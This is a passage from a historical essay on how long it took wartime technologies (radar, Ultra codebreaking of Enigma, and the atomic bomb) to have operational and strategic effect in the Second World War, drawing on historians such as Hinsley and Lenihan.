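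German mistakes helped too. Bombing damaged several radar stations, but the Luftwaffe soon stopped attacking them. When bombs hit the station at Poling, the RAF had a mobile set working nearby within about a day and a half, and German listeners who heard its signals concluded that the network was intact. Attacks on the fighters' airfields did more harm, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thinks they might have defeated the RAF if the Luftwaffe had not switched to bombing London.

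A more radical objection is that the air battle did not decide whether Germany invaded. Cumming (2007), in *Did Radar Win the Battle of Britain?*, joined a long dispute over whether the Royal Navy deserves the credit for preventing an invasion. Those who credit the navy argue that Germany's small surface fleet, badly weakened in Norway that spring, could not have protected slow barges from British warships, even if the RAF had been beaten. Others reply that without fighter cover, warships in the narrow Channel would have been exposed to German bombers. Since Germany never tried to cross, nobody can settle the question.

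Radar seems to have been necessary for the RAF to keep fighting by day with losses it could sustain. That is a narrower claim than saying radar saved Britain from invasion, and the difference affects the measured lag. If the navy alone would have stopped the invasion, radar's first strategic effect probably came in the Atlantic in 1943, about eight years after Daventry.

### Germany: better sets and a slower response

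The German Navy decided in April 1936 to put radar on its cruisers and battleships, years before radar was common in the British fleet. Germany's Freya set gave early warning of aircraft, and the later Würzburg could measure a target's height as well as its range and bearing. Both were better designed and built than Britain's Chain Home.

But their users had trouble acting on what the sets detected. On the second day of the war, German radar picked up British bombers heading for the port of Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. The defenders at that one port improved quickly. When the British returned on December 18, only 10 of 24 bombers got back, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

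Germany did not make the same improvement nationally for more than four years. The Luftwaffe treated radar as a way to save on ground observers and sent its reports over the observers' telephone network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, with no filter room to combine the reports. At night, observers would hear German fighters overhead and report them as intruders, controllers sent up more fighters to meet them, and the Germans shot at each other. The Luftwaffe did not put warning, guns and fighters under one central command until February 1944.

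Rivalry with the navy had already delayed the Luftwaffe's adoption of radar before the war. The navy kept its air-warning radar secret from the Luftwaffe until a demonstration in July 1938. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, was furious, and the navy told him to invent his own. The Luftwaffe ordered some sets anyway, but throughout the war the navy tried to obstruct the Luftwaffe's dealings with GEMA, the manufacturer.

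Strategy also gave only Britain a pressing reason to reorganize its air force around a warning device, because Britain feared bombers more than almost anything else, while Germany was preparing to attack. German intelligence also missed what the British were doing. In May 1939 the airship *Graf Zeppelin* flew along the English coast with radio receivers to investigate the tall towers. Its crew heard only static, while the towers' operators tracked the airship the whole way.

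### Opana: a detection without a response

In the United States, the Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft with a pulsed radar in late 1934, at a range of one mile, and both the navy and the army had operational sets by 1940. On December 7, 1941, the army had six mobile radars around the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Operators at one of them, Opana, detected the Japanese aircraft near the set's maximum range of 150 miles as they approached Pearl Harbor. The operators reported the aircraft and kept tracking them for almost 30 minutes.

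That was more time than Fighter Command usually had. But the information center that received the call had only two people on duty, no fighter controllers and no way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The senior officer had stood only one watch before. He took the echoes for a flight of American B-17 bombers and did not telephone the fighter headquarters. A call might have achieved little, because the fighters could not take off quickly under their alert status. So the United States had completed production, at least on a small scale, but not fielding or organization.

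The navy had prepared better. In February 1942, off Rabaul in the South Pacific, radar on the carrier *Lexington* gave its fighters enough warning to destroy incoming Japanese bombers well short of the ships. But in night battles between warships around Guadalcanal, the Americans suffered heavy losses in five actions between August and November 1942, although they had more and better radar than the Japanese. In January 1943 the navy began to give ships a Combat Information Center, a room where officers combined reports from radar and every other source, much as the RAF did on land.

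### Japan's separate programs

The Japanese engineer Hidetsugu Yagi invented a directional aerial in 1926 that Britain and the United States later used in their airborne radars. Japan's armed forces did not appreciate its value for radar until they captured British equipment at Singapore in 1942. By then the army had placed 120 crude radar sets along the coast facing the Soviet Union, but none of the navy's ships in the attack on Pearl Harbor had carried radar.

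The Japanese army and navy ran separate radar programs. Manufacturers had to keep separate development and production sections for each service, and needed permission to tell one about the other's equipment. The two services built independent warning networks for the home islands and for naval bases. They also used incompatible devices for identifying friendly aircraft, and when they tried to standardize the devices, they lost the ability to tell friend from foe. In 1945, Japanese radar was roughly at the level British radar had reached in 1940.

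It is unclear how much of this to blame on rivalry. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calls rivalry the most significant obstacle during the war, but also reports that American investigators afterwards put most weight on the high command's early failure to see what radar was for. Japan was also short of vacuum tubes and by one estimate had only 5 to 10% of the researchers that a full program required. Cooperation would have made better use of those researchers, but it could not have made up the shortage.

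### Window: a weapon that both sides held back

A cloud of foil strips could hide aircraft from radar by filling the screen with echoes. A strip reflects the radar's signal strongly when it is about half as long as the wavelength. British scientists had developed this countermeasure, code-named Window, by late 1941, and the RAF planned to use it in May 1942.

Britain then held Window back for more than a year, because its commanders feared that the Germans would copy the strips and blind British radars. Late in 1942 the RAF introduced radar sets for its night fighters and ground controllers that could detect aircraft through Window, and planning resumed. The chiefs of staff still objected, because the Luftwaffe might use Window to disrupt air support for the invasion of Sicily. Churchill approved its use on July 15, 1943, after the troops had landed.

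Germany also had foil strips and kept quiet about them for the same reason. Its leaders had even banned research into their properties, fearing that it would lead Germany to use them and the Allies to respond in kind. Each side was therefore guarding a secret the other already had. The ban probably made matters worse for Germany, since its engineers had no counter ready.

The RAF first dropped Window on the night of July 24, 1943, over Hamburg. Searchlights swung wildly, anti-aircraft guns fired blindly, and the night fighters could not find their targets. The RAF lost only 12 of 791 bombers. Raids over the following days killed tens of thousands of people in the city but did not end the war or stop German production, so even this success had no clear strategic effect of its own.

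German engineers recovered within months. They used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by motion, to separate fast aircraft from drifting foil. By the end of 1943 the Luftwaffe had modified about 1,500 Würzburg sets and was rushing out an airborne radar that Window did not affect. Its night fighters had their most successful period that winter.

Window's lag was therefore about 20 months, almost none of it due to manufacturing, and the usable period was about five months. Part of the wait was militarily sound, because using Window before late 1942 would have exposed British radars that could not yet be protected. The delay after that is harder to justify, because German raids on Britain were by then few and weak, while British bombers were regularly over Germany. The delay may have saved some lives in Sicily, but it left bomber crews without protection that was already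 available.

Britain saw how quickly the Germans could learn from captured equipment. H2S, a radar that showed the ground through cloud, was on only its second bombing mission when the Germans shot down a bomber carrying it near Rotterdam on February 2, 1943. They had a copy ready for testing within six months, and by the end of the year their night fighters could home in on H2S transmissions.

### Night fighters, U-boats and the cavity magnetron

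The Dowding system worked by day because a pilot guided to within a few miles of the enemy could see him. At night he could not, so the fighter needed its own radar. Tizard had foreseen this in 1936, but airborne sets were still inadequate when the Luftwaffe turned to night bombing in September 1940, and Britain at first had little protection. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for each bomber it shot down. More precise ground radars and a better airborne set then reduced this to 47, and in May the British shot down 102 bombers. The night raids largely ended that month, though Germany was also moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union.

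Airborne radar against submarines took longer still. The ASV Mark II set could detect a surfaced U-boat 10 to 20 miles away, and Britain ordered 4,000 in the spring of 1940. Bombing and the demand for night-fighter sets delayed production, so most patrol aircraft got theirs only in the second half of 1941. Even then the crews could seldom attack at night. The receiver had to switch off while each powerful pulse went out, so the radar could not detect anything closer than about three-quarters of a mile, and at that distance the crew could not yet see the submarine in the dark. The Leigh Light, a searchlight that entered service in June 1942, solved this problem.

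By then Britain could generate strong centimeter waves. In February 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, first ran a cavity magnetron, a small device that produced powerful pulses at a wavelength of about 10 centimeters. German researchers had studied such wavelengths during the 1930s but lacked a strong enough source, and in January 1939 officials directed them to concentrate on longer waves.

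Tizard took the magnetron to the United States in September 1940. Bell Laboratories quickly began producing it, and within a month the Americans had a new radar program. Their Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed 150 radar systems during the war. Sharing the device gave Britain access to far more engineers and factories than it had at home.

Patrol aircraft began using centimeter-wave radar against U-boats in early 1943. The submarines carried receivers that could detect the older radar but not the new wavelength. In May Germany lost 41 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. The magnetron's lag was therefore a little over three years. The magnetron itself was mass-produced quickly, but engineers had to design complete radars around it, and then Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, had to compete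 with Bomber Command for the finished sets.

How much the magnetron contributed to the victory is uncertain. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that even the older ASV Mark II radar helped reduce the number of ships sunk per U-boat lost to 10, and that this figure had fallen to 0.8 by the spring of 1943. It attributes the later fall to radar, Leigh Lights and operational research, together with codebreaking, which showed the Allies where to send their aircraft.

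## Ultra, 1932 to 1945: reading enemy messages and acting on them

The codebreaking that helped Allied aircraft find U-boats in 1943 began in Poland more than ten years earlier. In December 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski broke Enigma, the machine cipher of the German armed forces. Britain was reading German air force messages regularly by the spring of 1940, but decrypts did not contribute to a victory until February 1941. They first had a strategic effect in the second half of that year, when they helped convoys avoid U-boats. Britain's lag was therefore about a year to the first operational use and 15 to 20 months to the first strategic effect.

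Ultra was the British name for intelligence obtained by breaking the enemy's most important ciphers. The codebreakers had to start again every midnight, when the Germans changed their settings, whereas a radar station kept working until the enemy found a way to counter it. A larger change in German procedure could stop the codebreakers from reading messages for months, even if the Germans did not suspect their ciphers had been broken.

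### Why a break did not last

An Enigma machine looked like a typewriter. Each keystroke sent a current through a row of rotors and lit a lamp under the enciphered letter. The wiring in each rotor swapped one letter for another, and a plugboard swapped further pairs of letters. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so the same key could light a different lamp each time. The recipient read the message by typing the enciphered text into a machine with the same settings.

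The Germans expected to lose some machines to the enemy, so they relied on the settings for security. Three rotors had 26³ = 17,576 possible starting positions and, if the operator chose them from a set of five, 60 possible orders. With *L* cables, the number of ways to connect the plugboard was

$$\frac{26!}{(26-2L)!\;L!\;2^{L}}$$

which is about 150 trillion for ten cables. Everyone on a radio network used the same settings, known as a key. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, recalled that Germany at one time had about fifty Enigma keys in use, each changing daily. Finding the settings for one of them gave Britain a day's messages from one network and nothing from the others.

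Before the war German operators had only three rotors, which could be arranged in six orders, and they enciphered each message's starting position twice. Rejewski's team exploited the repetition and built a machine for each order. In December 1938 the Germans added two more rotors to choose from, which raised the number of orders to 60. The Poles could not provide the ten times as much equipment they now needed, so after reading Enigma through six years of peace, they had lost most of their access by the time Germany invaded in September 1939. They had handed their methods to the British and French near Warsaw on July 25, 1939.

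In the same month the mathematician Alan Turing joined Bletchley Park, the country house where Britain's Government Code and Cypher School worked. He developed a method that did not depend on the repeated letters, and *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* describes it as far more powerful than the Polish one. Turing's method used "cribs", or guesses at the wording of a message. One German post in North Africa, for example, regularly sent the phrase *Keine besonderen Ereignisse*, meaning "nothing to report".

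Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so a codebreaker could slide the guessed phrase along the ciphertext and rule out any position where a letter lined up with itself. If the ciphertext is effectively random, a wrong position for a phrase of *n* letters passes this test with probability (25/26)ⁿ, or 38% for the 25 letters of the North African phrase.

Turing's machine, the bombe, used the positions that survived. The true settings had to turn each guessed letter into the ciphertext letter paired with it. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and rejected those that led to a contradiction, such as a plugboard that connected one letter to two others. It stopped at the few remaining candidates, which staff tested by hand.

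The first bombe arrived in March 1940. On May 1 the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, which ended the Polish method. Careless German operators kept the air force keys readable until better bombes were running later in the year. The navy's keys were much harder to break, and its operators chose three rotors from eight, which gave 336 possible orders, so a full bombe run took more than five times as long as for an air force key. According to Hinsley, Britain had to capture settings before the bombes could break into any keys except the air force's.

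### A year of decrypts with little use

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, an earlier lecture, Hinsley (1992) explains why the first year of regular decrypts achieved so little. Britain produced large numbers of them during the German campaigns in Norway and France, but it had no secure procedures for sending them to commanders and too little expertise in using them.

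Hinsley finds no substance in claims that Ultra was of value in the Battle of Britain or in the bombing of British cities that followed. Before the Luftwaffe bombed Coventry on November 14, 1940, decrypts had warned of a large raid, but the British could not tell from them that Coventry was the target. The RAF located the Germans' navigation beams over the city only that afternoon, and its attempts to jam them and to intercept the bombers largely failed. Churchill expected an attack on London and returned there that evening. The most famous claim about Ultra in this period is the false story that he knew the target from Ultra and let the city burn to protect the secret. F. W. Winterbotham, an RAF officer who had organized the distribution of Ultra, made the story popular in a 1974 book.

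Ultra first contributed to a victory in February 1941, when the British defeated the Italian army in North Africa, though Hinsley gives more of the credit to intelligence from tactical codes. Regular Ultra signals to British headquarters in Cairo began in March. At the end of that month, a few German and Italian decrypts gave the Mediterranean fleet enough warning to catch the Italian fleet off Cape Matapan in Greece. But the Cairo service averaged no more than one signal a day in its first month, because the officers at Bletchley were afraid of giving the secret away.

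### From a German transmitter to a British general

The handling of one signal shows which steps took time. On May 21, 1941, the second day of Germany's airborne invasion of Crete, German forces sent a situation report that the airfield at Maleme had been usable since 5:30 that morning. Operators at a British listening station wrote down the enciphered letters and sent them to Bletchley. In Hut 6, which handled army and air force Enigma, staff typed the text into a machine set to the day's key. In Hut 3, others filled in missing letters, translated the German, judged what was important and drafted a signal.

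The signal left at 1:35 p.m., eight hours after the Germans could first use the airfield at Maleme. It carried a note that General Bernard Freyberg, the commander on Crete, had not been informed, and Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, finds no sign that the signal ever reached him. It might have been his first news of what had happened there. The signal also omitted the German report's accurate statement that resistance on the airfield's eastern edge had collapsed.

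Some signals were faster. One left Bletchley three hours and 25 minutes after the Germans had sent the original message, but it wrongly reported that Maleme was already in German hands. Others took much longer. Late on May 21 a German general sent orders for landings on the morning of May 22, but they did not appear in Bletchley's reports until May 23.

Delays varied greatly between ciphers and over time, as Hinsley's lectures and the Naval Historical Society of Australia show:

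| Cipher | Period | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-priority Enigma keys | at Bletchley's best | solved by breakfast, then read as messages arrived |
| Main naval key | August 1941 to February 1942 | up to 36 hours |
| German army in North Africa | May 1942 | at least a week |
| German army in North Africa | from June 1942 | 24 hours on average |
| "Fish", the High Command's teleprinter ciphers | from late 1942 | five to seven days |

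Some messages lost less value than others when they were read late. Enigma messages mostly carried orders for that day or the next, so Hinsley thought them useless after a week. Fish messages carried long discussions between Berlin and its senior commanders, which could stay useful for about a month.

### Twenty clerks and twenty typists

Each step in reading Enigma messages was short of equipment or staff time. In March 1941 Britain needed an estimated 190 radio receivers at home to intercept Enigma traffic but had 72. At the end of 1940 it had only two bombes. After Hut 6 had solved a key, its staff typed out the messages in their spare time, and by July 1941 they had a backlog of several hundred thousand groups of letters.

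By the autumn the supply of bombes had improved, and the worst shortage was of clerks. On October 21, 1941, Turing and three colleagues, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, went over their superiors' heads and wrote to Churchill. Their appeal, reprinted as *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), described how small the shortages were. A section that used punched-card machines to help find the naval keys had stopped working at night because it lacked about 20 untrained clerks, and this delayed the keys by at least 12 hours every day. Since May, Hut 6 had been unable to decode all the messages intercepted in the Middle East because it lacked about 20 trained typists.

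When a key lasted 24 hours, a 12-hour delay made much of the day's information old before anyone could read it. More bombes would not have helped with messages waiting for a typist. The four men had tried the normal channels for months and believed outside officials did not understand the work's importance. Secrecy probably made this worse, since hardly anyone who allocated clerks could know what the clerks were for.

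Churchill replied the next day with an order to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* records that on November 18 his chief military assistant reported that Bletchley's staff needs were "being very rapidly met", though not yet completely. Milner-Barry remembered the obstacles disappearing almost from that day. The bottleneck had lasted since at least May, but it began to clear within a month once someone with enough authority knew about it. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944.

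### Rules for using a secret

If the Germans had suspected that Enigma was insecure, they could have made it much harder to break. Britain therefore restricted who could receive Ultra and what they could do with it. Special liaison units, small teams with their own radios and cipher machines, served the major headquarters in the field. An officer typically handed the commander a summary, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, did not want raw Ultra sent below the headquarters of an army, because the enemy might overrun smaller formations. Many recipients believed the information came from a spy.

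Commanders also needed a plausible second source before they acted. The British knew when supply ships would cross the Mediterranean to General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa because Bletchley had broken an Italian cipher in June 1941. Before attacking a ship, they had to have an aircraft or submarine "discover" it and send a sighting report that the enemy could intercept. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25.

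Britain found it harder to explain why convoys kept avoiding U-boats, so it spread false rumors of a radar that could detect submerged submarines hundreds of miles away. When the Germans investigated, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and they blamed the radar.

The second-source rule took time to satisfy but seldom stopped the attacks on shipping. During the British offensive of November 1941, losses rose from 20% to 50% of the ships sailing to Rommel. Germany, still unaware of Ultra, responded by sending U-boats and more aircraft to the Mediterranean. The aircraft suppressed the British base on Malta, from which many of the attacks came, and by the end of the year this had cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts.

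Britain did not apply the rules consistently. Lenihan notes that the navy seized two German weather trawlers for their Enigma documents in May and June 1941 without a cover story. General Maitland Wilson also used Ultra in Greece that spring without a cover story. During the battle for Crete, the Germans intercepted one Ultra message to Freyberg, apparently because the British had sent it by a less secure route than usual.

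### Crete: foreknowledge without victory

Crete is the most disputed case of wasted Ultra intelligence. On May 6, 1941, two weeks before the invasion, Bletchley sent out an outline of the German plan. Parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, transport aircraft would then land more troops, and others would come by sea. A fuller summary followed on May 13. About 42,000 Allied troops faced 22,000 attacking Germans. On the first day, the Germans suffered more than 1,800 casualties and captured none of the airfields. That night, the New Zealand battalion on Hill 107, overlooking Maleme, withdrew because its commander wrongly believed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. The Germans took the hill unopposed and were soon landing about 20 transport aircraft an hour. The Allied evacuation ended on the night of May 31.

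Freyberg's son Paul blamed the secrecy rules. In *The truth about Crete* (The Spectator, 1991), he wrote that his father had wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, but that General Archibald Wavell, the commander-in-chief in Cairo, refused because the information came from Ultra alone. By this account, Wavell said London would rather lose Crete than endanger the secret. The evidence comes partly from a conversation in 1963, more than twenty years after the battle. But a court of inquiry into the battle also mentioned an alternative plan for defending Maleme that nobody carried out, and Lenihan finds Paul Freyberg persuasive on this point.

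Another explanation is that the defense was weak. Freyberg had more men than the Germans and, according to Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, more heavy weapons, but the Luftwaffe controlled the air. On May 23 the RAF sent 12 Hurricane fighters to the island. British ships mistook the first six for German planes, shot down two and drove off three. By the end, only one of the 12 survived on the island. Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg while working in Hut 3, concluded that winning a battle takes force as well as foreknowledge.

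Permission to redeploy might only have moved the weak point. The obvious reinforcements for Maleme were the Greek troops at Kastelli, 15 miles to the west, who defeated 72 parachutists that landed there on the first day. If the Greeks had left, those Germans would have landed unopposed and could have brought in tanks to attack Maleme from the west.

Other historians put more weight on mistakes. Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg misread an Ultra signal on May 21, expected an attack from the sea, and so delayed the counterattack on Maleme. In NZHistory's *The Controversies*, Ian McGibbon calls this too simple, because only two battalions were to attack and fresh German troops had already landed. He also describes failures unrelated to Ultra. Neighboring battalions did not see the signal rockets from Hill 107, and their brigade commander stayed far from the fighting.

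Lenihan goes further and argues that Ultra made no difference to the battle. British commanders had identified the same airfields as the likely targets before the decrypts mentioned Crete, and had placed their troops accordingly. Once the fighting began, the signals came too late and were incomplete. Freyberg received no signal about the heavy German losses on May 20, or about the German decision that evening to stake everything on Maleme. Knowing either might have prompted an early counterattack. Hinsley credits Ultra with the very heavy losses the Germans suffered in winning, but he later doubted Bletchley's wartime belief that commanders had misused its intelligence.

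The secrecy rule may well have kept Freyberg from defending Maleme better, and since the Germans came close to defeat there, extra troops could have been enough to beat them. But the rule did not cause the lack of aircraft, the poor communications or the withdrawal from Hill 107. The battle therefore does not show that Britain lost Crete to protect Ultra, even if Wavell was prepared to risk losing it.

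### The Atlantic, and a blackout on one side only

The lag was far shorter at sea, a matter of weeks. In early June 1941 Bletchley began reading messages in the main naval key with little delay, and shipping losses fell the next month. The Admiralty already directed convoys by radio from London, so it could act on a decrypt by ordering a convoy to change course, without new weapons or a trained army.

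U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, and 120,000 tons a month from July to December. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in the monthly average accounts for only about a million tons over six months. The rest comes from assuming that a growing U-boat fleet would otherwise have sunk more. In his second lecture, however, Hinsley gives the same saving for only the last four months of the year.

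Other changes also contributed to the fall. Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley counts this as an indirect success for Ultra, because attacks on Rommel's supplies had forced the move, but the move was not due to rerouting convoys. The US Navy also began escorting convoys in the western Atlantic that September. Ultra was probably the largest cause, as Hinsley believes, but the figure of 350 ships is much less certain than the monthly losses.

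On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats adopted a new key and a machine with a fourth rotor. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* describes two versions of the new rotor and two matching reflectors, the parts that sent the current back through the rotors. These made four combinations, each with 26 settings, so a three-rotor bombe faced up to 104 times as much work. Bletchley had no four-rotor bombes and far too few three-rotor ones. It could not read the U-boats' messages again until December.

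The codebreakers regained access after British sailors took codebooks from the sinking submarine *U-559* in October 1942, including one for short weather reports. Many shore stations still had three-rotor machines, and to communicate with them a U-boat set its fourth wheel to a neutral position that made its machine behave like a three-rotor one. The existing bombes could therefore use cribs from the weather reports to find the machine's settings. In March 1943 the Germans changed the weather codebook, and Sale records another blackout until the codebreakers found a way in through the U-boats' brief reports of sighted convoys.

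German codebreakers were meanwhile reading Allied convoy signals. They had broken a British naval cipher that was later shared with the Americans. Hinsley dates this success from 1940 to the end of 1942, but most naval histories date its end to June 1943, when the Allies replaced the cipher. So for most of 1942 Germany could read messages about where convoys were going, while Britain could not read the orders to U-boats. Britain had more codebreakers and better machines, yet it was behind in the contest that mattered most to its survival. Germany also read the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, which helped Rommel in the months when he was most dangerous.

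The blackout provides a rough test of Ultra's value. Its effect was hard to see at first because most U-boats had moved to the American coast, where ships often sailed without convoys. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, losses rose sharply. Losses fell after codebreakers ended the blackout in December, even though the number of U-boats was still growing. But in March 1943 they again approached a level that Britain could not have sustained. Hinsley explains that there were now too many U-boats for convoys to avoid, so information alone could no longer protect them. The Allies won that spring by attacking with stronger escorts, more long-range aircraft, carriers and centimeter-wave radar. Ultra helped them concentrate these forces where the U-boats were.

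### By how much did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley argued in 1993 that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He did not think it won the war, because Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union survived the German invasion, and the United States then joined the Allies, who would eventually have won without Ultra.

Hinsley argued that without Ultra, Rommel would have reached Cairo in the summer of 1942, as the British commander, General Claude Auchinleck, believed at the time. The Allies would then have needed at least another year to clear North Africa, which would have ruled out a Normandy landing in 1944. If they had given up on the Mediterranean and prepared to invade France directly, they would have had to ship men and supplies across the Atlantic while the U-boats were still undefeated. He thought a landing would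 have been impossible before 1946. By then Germany would have finished its coastal defenses and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service, so the fighting after the landing would also have taken longer.

Every step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on most of them being true and assumes that the Allies would have found few other ways to make up for the loss. Hinsley mentions that they might have moved ships and aircraft from the Pacific. His account of the 1942 campaign also shows that Ultra had limits. It gave the British a month's notice of Rommel's attack at Gazala, but they still lost, partly because the army decrypts were a week late. At El Alamein that autumn, he considers Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft more important than Ultra. He also sometimes gave a lower estimate. The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence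 work* reports his view as certainly one year and perhaps as much as two.

A larger difficulty is that Soviet armies were already driving the Germans back by 1944 and might have reached Berlin without a landing in France. Hinsley raised this possibility in 1992 but thought nobody could say what would have happened.

When a questioner at the 1993 lecture asked about the atomic bomb, Hinsley said that strict counterfactual history could not really take it into account, but conceded that the chances of the Allies dropping it on Germany would have been "quite high". Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the first bomb fell on Japan, and the historian John Keegan has suggested that Ultra may have shortened the war by as little as those three months. That estimate assumes that the few bombs available in 1945 would have made Germany surrender.

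## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1953: fast first use and a slow arsenal

The United States used its first atomic bombs almost as fast as it could make them. It tested one in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9. No other country had the bomb for another four years, but American leaders found it much harder to benefit from that monopoly than to use the bomb against Japan.

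The United States first used the bomb in war three weeks after testing it. If the bombs brought about Japan's surrender on August 15, the first strategic effect came about a month after the test. Historians dispute whether they did, and some, such as Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, give more weight to the Soviet Union's declaration of war on Japan on August 8.

### Why the last step took only three weeks

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938, but the American effort to build a bomb was small for about half the time between then and the first test. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, President Roosevelt gave the bomb top priority only after the United States entered the war in December 1941. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the army's program to build it, in September 1942. *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985) describes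 scientists gathering at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1943 to design the weapon.

The larger task was industrial, and most of the project's workers built or ran the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, the two materials that could sustain an explosive chain reaction. *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by Atomic Archive, puts peak employment at about 130,000 and compares the project's size to that of the American car industry. Some participants later doubted that Congress would have allowed spending on that scale in peacetime.

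Los Alamos designed two bombs. The simpler one fired one piece of uranium into another, like a gun. The other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, a method called implosion. Scientists were so confident in the gun design that they never tested it, so the Hiroshima bomb depended on having enough uranium, not on the July test of the implosion design. The implosion design was used on Nagasaki 24 days after that test.

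These lags were short because the Army Air Forces had started preparing long before the bomb existed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wendover's Atomic Secret* dates the conversion of the first B-29 bomber to January 1944, a year and a half before the test. Mechanics spent 6,000 hours turning its two bomb bays into a single 33-foot bay. Los Alamos later shortened the gun-type bomb, and the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs* describes the prototype's return to two bays, with a stronger release for a 9,700-pound bomb.

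The crews trained at Wendover, a remote airfield in Utah, in a unit that became the 509th Composite Group. On April 23, 1945, Groves wrote to the secretary of war that an implosion bomb would not be ready by late spring, as had been hoped. In the same memo, which Makhijani quotes, he reported that the air group was already organized, trained and equipped. *Fat Man* describes the two concrete-lined pits with hydraulic lifts that engineers built on Tinian, an island within range of Japan, because the bombs had to be loaded into the aircraft from below. A committee began choosing target cities in late April.

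Parts of the uranium bomb left San Francisco by cruiser on the day of the test and reached Tinian on July 26. By then the War Department had ordered the 509th to attack as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. If the Army Air Forces had waited for the test before converting the first bomber, and then worked at the same pace, the first attack might have come as late as the start of 1947. They would surely have worked faster, but could hardly have trained a new unit and prepared its base in three weeks.

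American leaders did not expect two bombs to be enough. National Geographic (2020) reports that they planned to keep using atomic bombs and to invade Japan as well. On July 30 Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect three or four bombs in September, about as many in October, at least five in November and seven in December, for a total of at least 18 by the end of the year. Truman stopped the bombing on the day after Nagasaki, Japan surrendered, and the United States did not reach those numbers that year.

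### Thirteen bombs, none of them assembled

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the number of weapons and their total explosive power, which together give the average power per weapon. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons in stockpile | Weapons built that year | Average yield (kilotons) |
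|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 62 |

From 1946 on, these counts are for the middle of the year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives much higher numbers, including 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but each of its figures up to 1956 is the average of two successive Department of Energy figures, rounded up. They are probably estimates for the end of each calendar year, so they are not evidence of a larger stockpile.

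The United States built four bombs in the accounting year 1947, fewer than Groves had expected to build in December 1945 alone. On April 3, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the program in January, went to the White House to explain the state of the arsenal. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, Truman read a short report with the number of bombs left blank. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, said the number aloud, and Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who knew how to assemble them had broken up, and that the military had not finished training replacements.

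In some ways, the United States was less ready to use the bomb in 1947 than in August 1945. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one implosion bomb. The army had converted a total of 65 B-29s to carry the bomb, but by Rosenberg's count only about 30 were able to do so through 1948, all of them with the 509th in New Mexico.

Production had slowed for several reasons. Most of the famous scientists had left Los Alamos, and its temporary buildings were falling apart. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made the plutonium, were in precarious condition, and the process for extracting it wasted large amounts of scarce uranium. The plants that made uranium-235 ran well, but the only bomb design that used their output was the inefficient gun type.

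Better designs relieved the shortage. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested three new bombs in the Pacific, including one that released nearly twice the energy of the 1945 test. Some of the new designs combined uranium and plutonium, so the same factories could supply more bombs and more powerful ones.

Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). If the stockpile grew steadily between the mid-year counts, it passed 400 around March 1951. That was more than five and a half years after Hiroshima and about 19 months after the first Soviet test.

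### Secrecy and civilian custody

Hardly anyone who had to plan around the stockpile knew its size. In February 1947 the commission's own scientific advisers could get the figures only by word of mouth, with military officers present and notebooks closed, and only to within 20%. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

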